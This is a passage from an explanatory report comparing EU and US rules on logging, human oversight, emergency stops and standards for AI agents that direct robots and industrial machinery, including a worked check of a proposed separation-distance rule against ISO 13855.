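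Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for that modification. A change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. A new prompt will rarely meet this definition, but a heavy new gripper might. A change that doesn't meet it can still make the acceptance tests out of date.

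### Articles 12 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act has more detailed rules on logs and oversight, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system can override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not require them to approve every command, and its only rule on confirmation by two people applies to remote biometric identification.

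Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the dates and the treatment of machinery.

| Type of high-risk system | Application of Articles 12 and 14 |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as AI safety components in the water supply | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Products still fully under the AI Act, such as many medical devices | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
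| Machinery | Not directly; equivalent rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Articles 12 and 14. Until standards for those requirements exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to support a claim of conformity. Older advice may therefore give the wrong date for these duties. RCAN says its approval procedure satisfies Article 14, but that duty doesn't yet exist.

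It is uncertain whether a planning agent will count as high-risk. The amended definition of a safety component covers parts that prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and parts whose failure endangers them. Under the Omnibus, AI intended solely for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. An agent that directs a robot arm is intended for automation, but its failure can injure someone. Under the Act's 2024 wording, high-risk status also depended on the product needing an outside assessment, which most machines don't need. Many agents that move machines may therefore never fall under these rules.

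Trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years and that standards can't replace legal rights. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record the driver could use to find out why. EUROGIP, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), counters that the legislators say they aim to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, though the result depends on the rules the Commission writes.

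The gap is narrower than the critics suggest, because the Machinery Regulation's own logging rules start in January 2027. Their forklift example still shows a weakness in those rules. The Regulation provides for the logs only to prove conformity to an authority that asks for them, and gives an injured driver no right to see them.

### US workplace rules and the CISA guidance

US federal workplace law puts the main duty on the employer rather than the manufacturer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. Under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's machine guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires protection from moving parts. Its lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires workers to isolate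 a machine from its energy sources before servicing it. Pressing an emergency stop button does not count as isolation.

None of these general rules requires trust tiers, approval of each command or an emergency stop on every machine. Voluntary robot standards still matter legally because OSHA can use them as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* also offers guidance for critical infrastructure, but it creates no legal duties. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

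CISA's guidance warns that AI models of an industrial process can drift over time and that safety processes may be bypassed. It recommends clear human-in-the-loop processes and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. Drift is a good reason to repeat acceptance tests on a schedule as well as after each change, because the process can change while the software stays the same.

The table shows the position in December 2026.

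| Control | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Independent emergency stop | Emergency stop required on most machines; independence from the agent follows only indirectly | No general federal requirement; recommended in robot standards |
| Human confirmation | Not required for each command; broader oversight duties for high-risk AI begin in December 2027 | Not generally required; CISA recommends human involvement in critical infrastructure |
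| Minimum trust tier | Not required; from January 2027, self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and space | Not required |

### The dispute over learned models

Engineers disagree about whether existing robot standards can cover a machine that a learned model directs. Van der Laan (2026), a sceptic, argues in *When Your Agent Has Arms* that checks at the design stage are necessary but insufficient, because the same prompt can lead to different actions and so there is no single expected behaviour to verify. He also warns that a sequence of individually authorised steps can be dangerous, as with the acid and bleach valves, so he wants software to check every action against everything that has happened so far. He wrote the article with the founder of Kyvvu, which sells such software, and it reports no test on a physical machine.

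In the two-board prototype described earlier, Huang and colleagues try to fit AI into the existing standards by using a language model only to help write a fixed rule, which engineers then have to verify. The rule lets the robot continue only while

d ≥ v·T + b

where d is the distance to the person, v the highest speed at which the two can approach each other, T the delay before the stop signal, and b an allowance for braking. They suggest setting b at 1.5 times the braking distance.

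The workshop robot shows why the verification matters. The robot and a walking person approach each other at up to 2.6 m/s. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a maximum braking distance of about 0.3 metres, the rule requires a separation of only 0.71 metres. This is about a quarter of the 2.87 metres calculated from ISO 13855, mainly because the rule ignores the person's reach and their movement while the robot brakes. If the person kept walking, the robot would still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when they met.

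The prototype also uses a learned model to recognise people while the robot runs. The researchers limit how long recognition may take, but this doesn't show how often the model overlooks someone.

Existing standards work well for conventional scanners, relays and brakes, which must stop the arm regardless of why it is moving. They are much weaker when a learned model performs the safety function, and EUROGIP notes that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. Existing standards also do not establish whether a permitted motion is the right one. A builder who wants to rely on them should keep the safety functions conventional and treat the agent as an unreliable source of commands.
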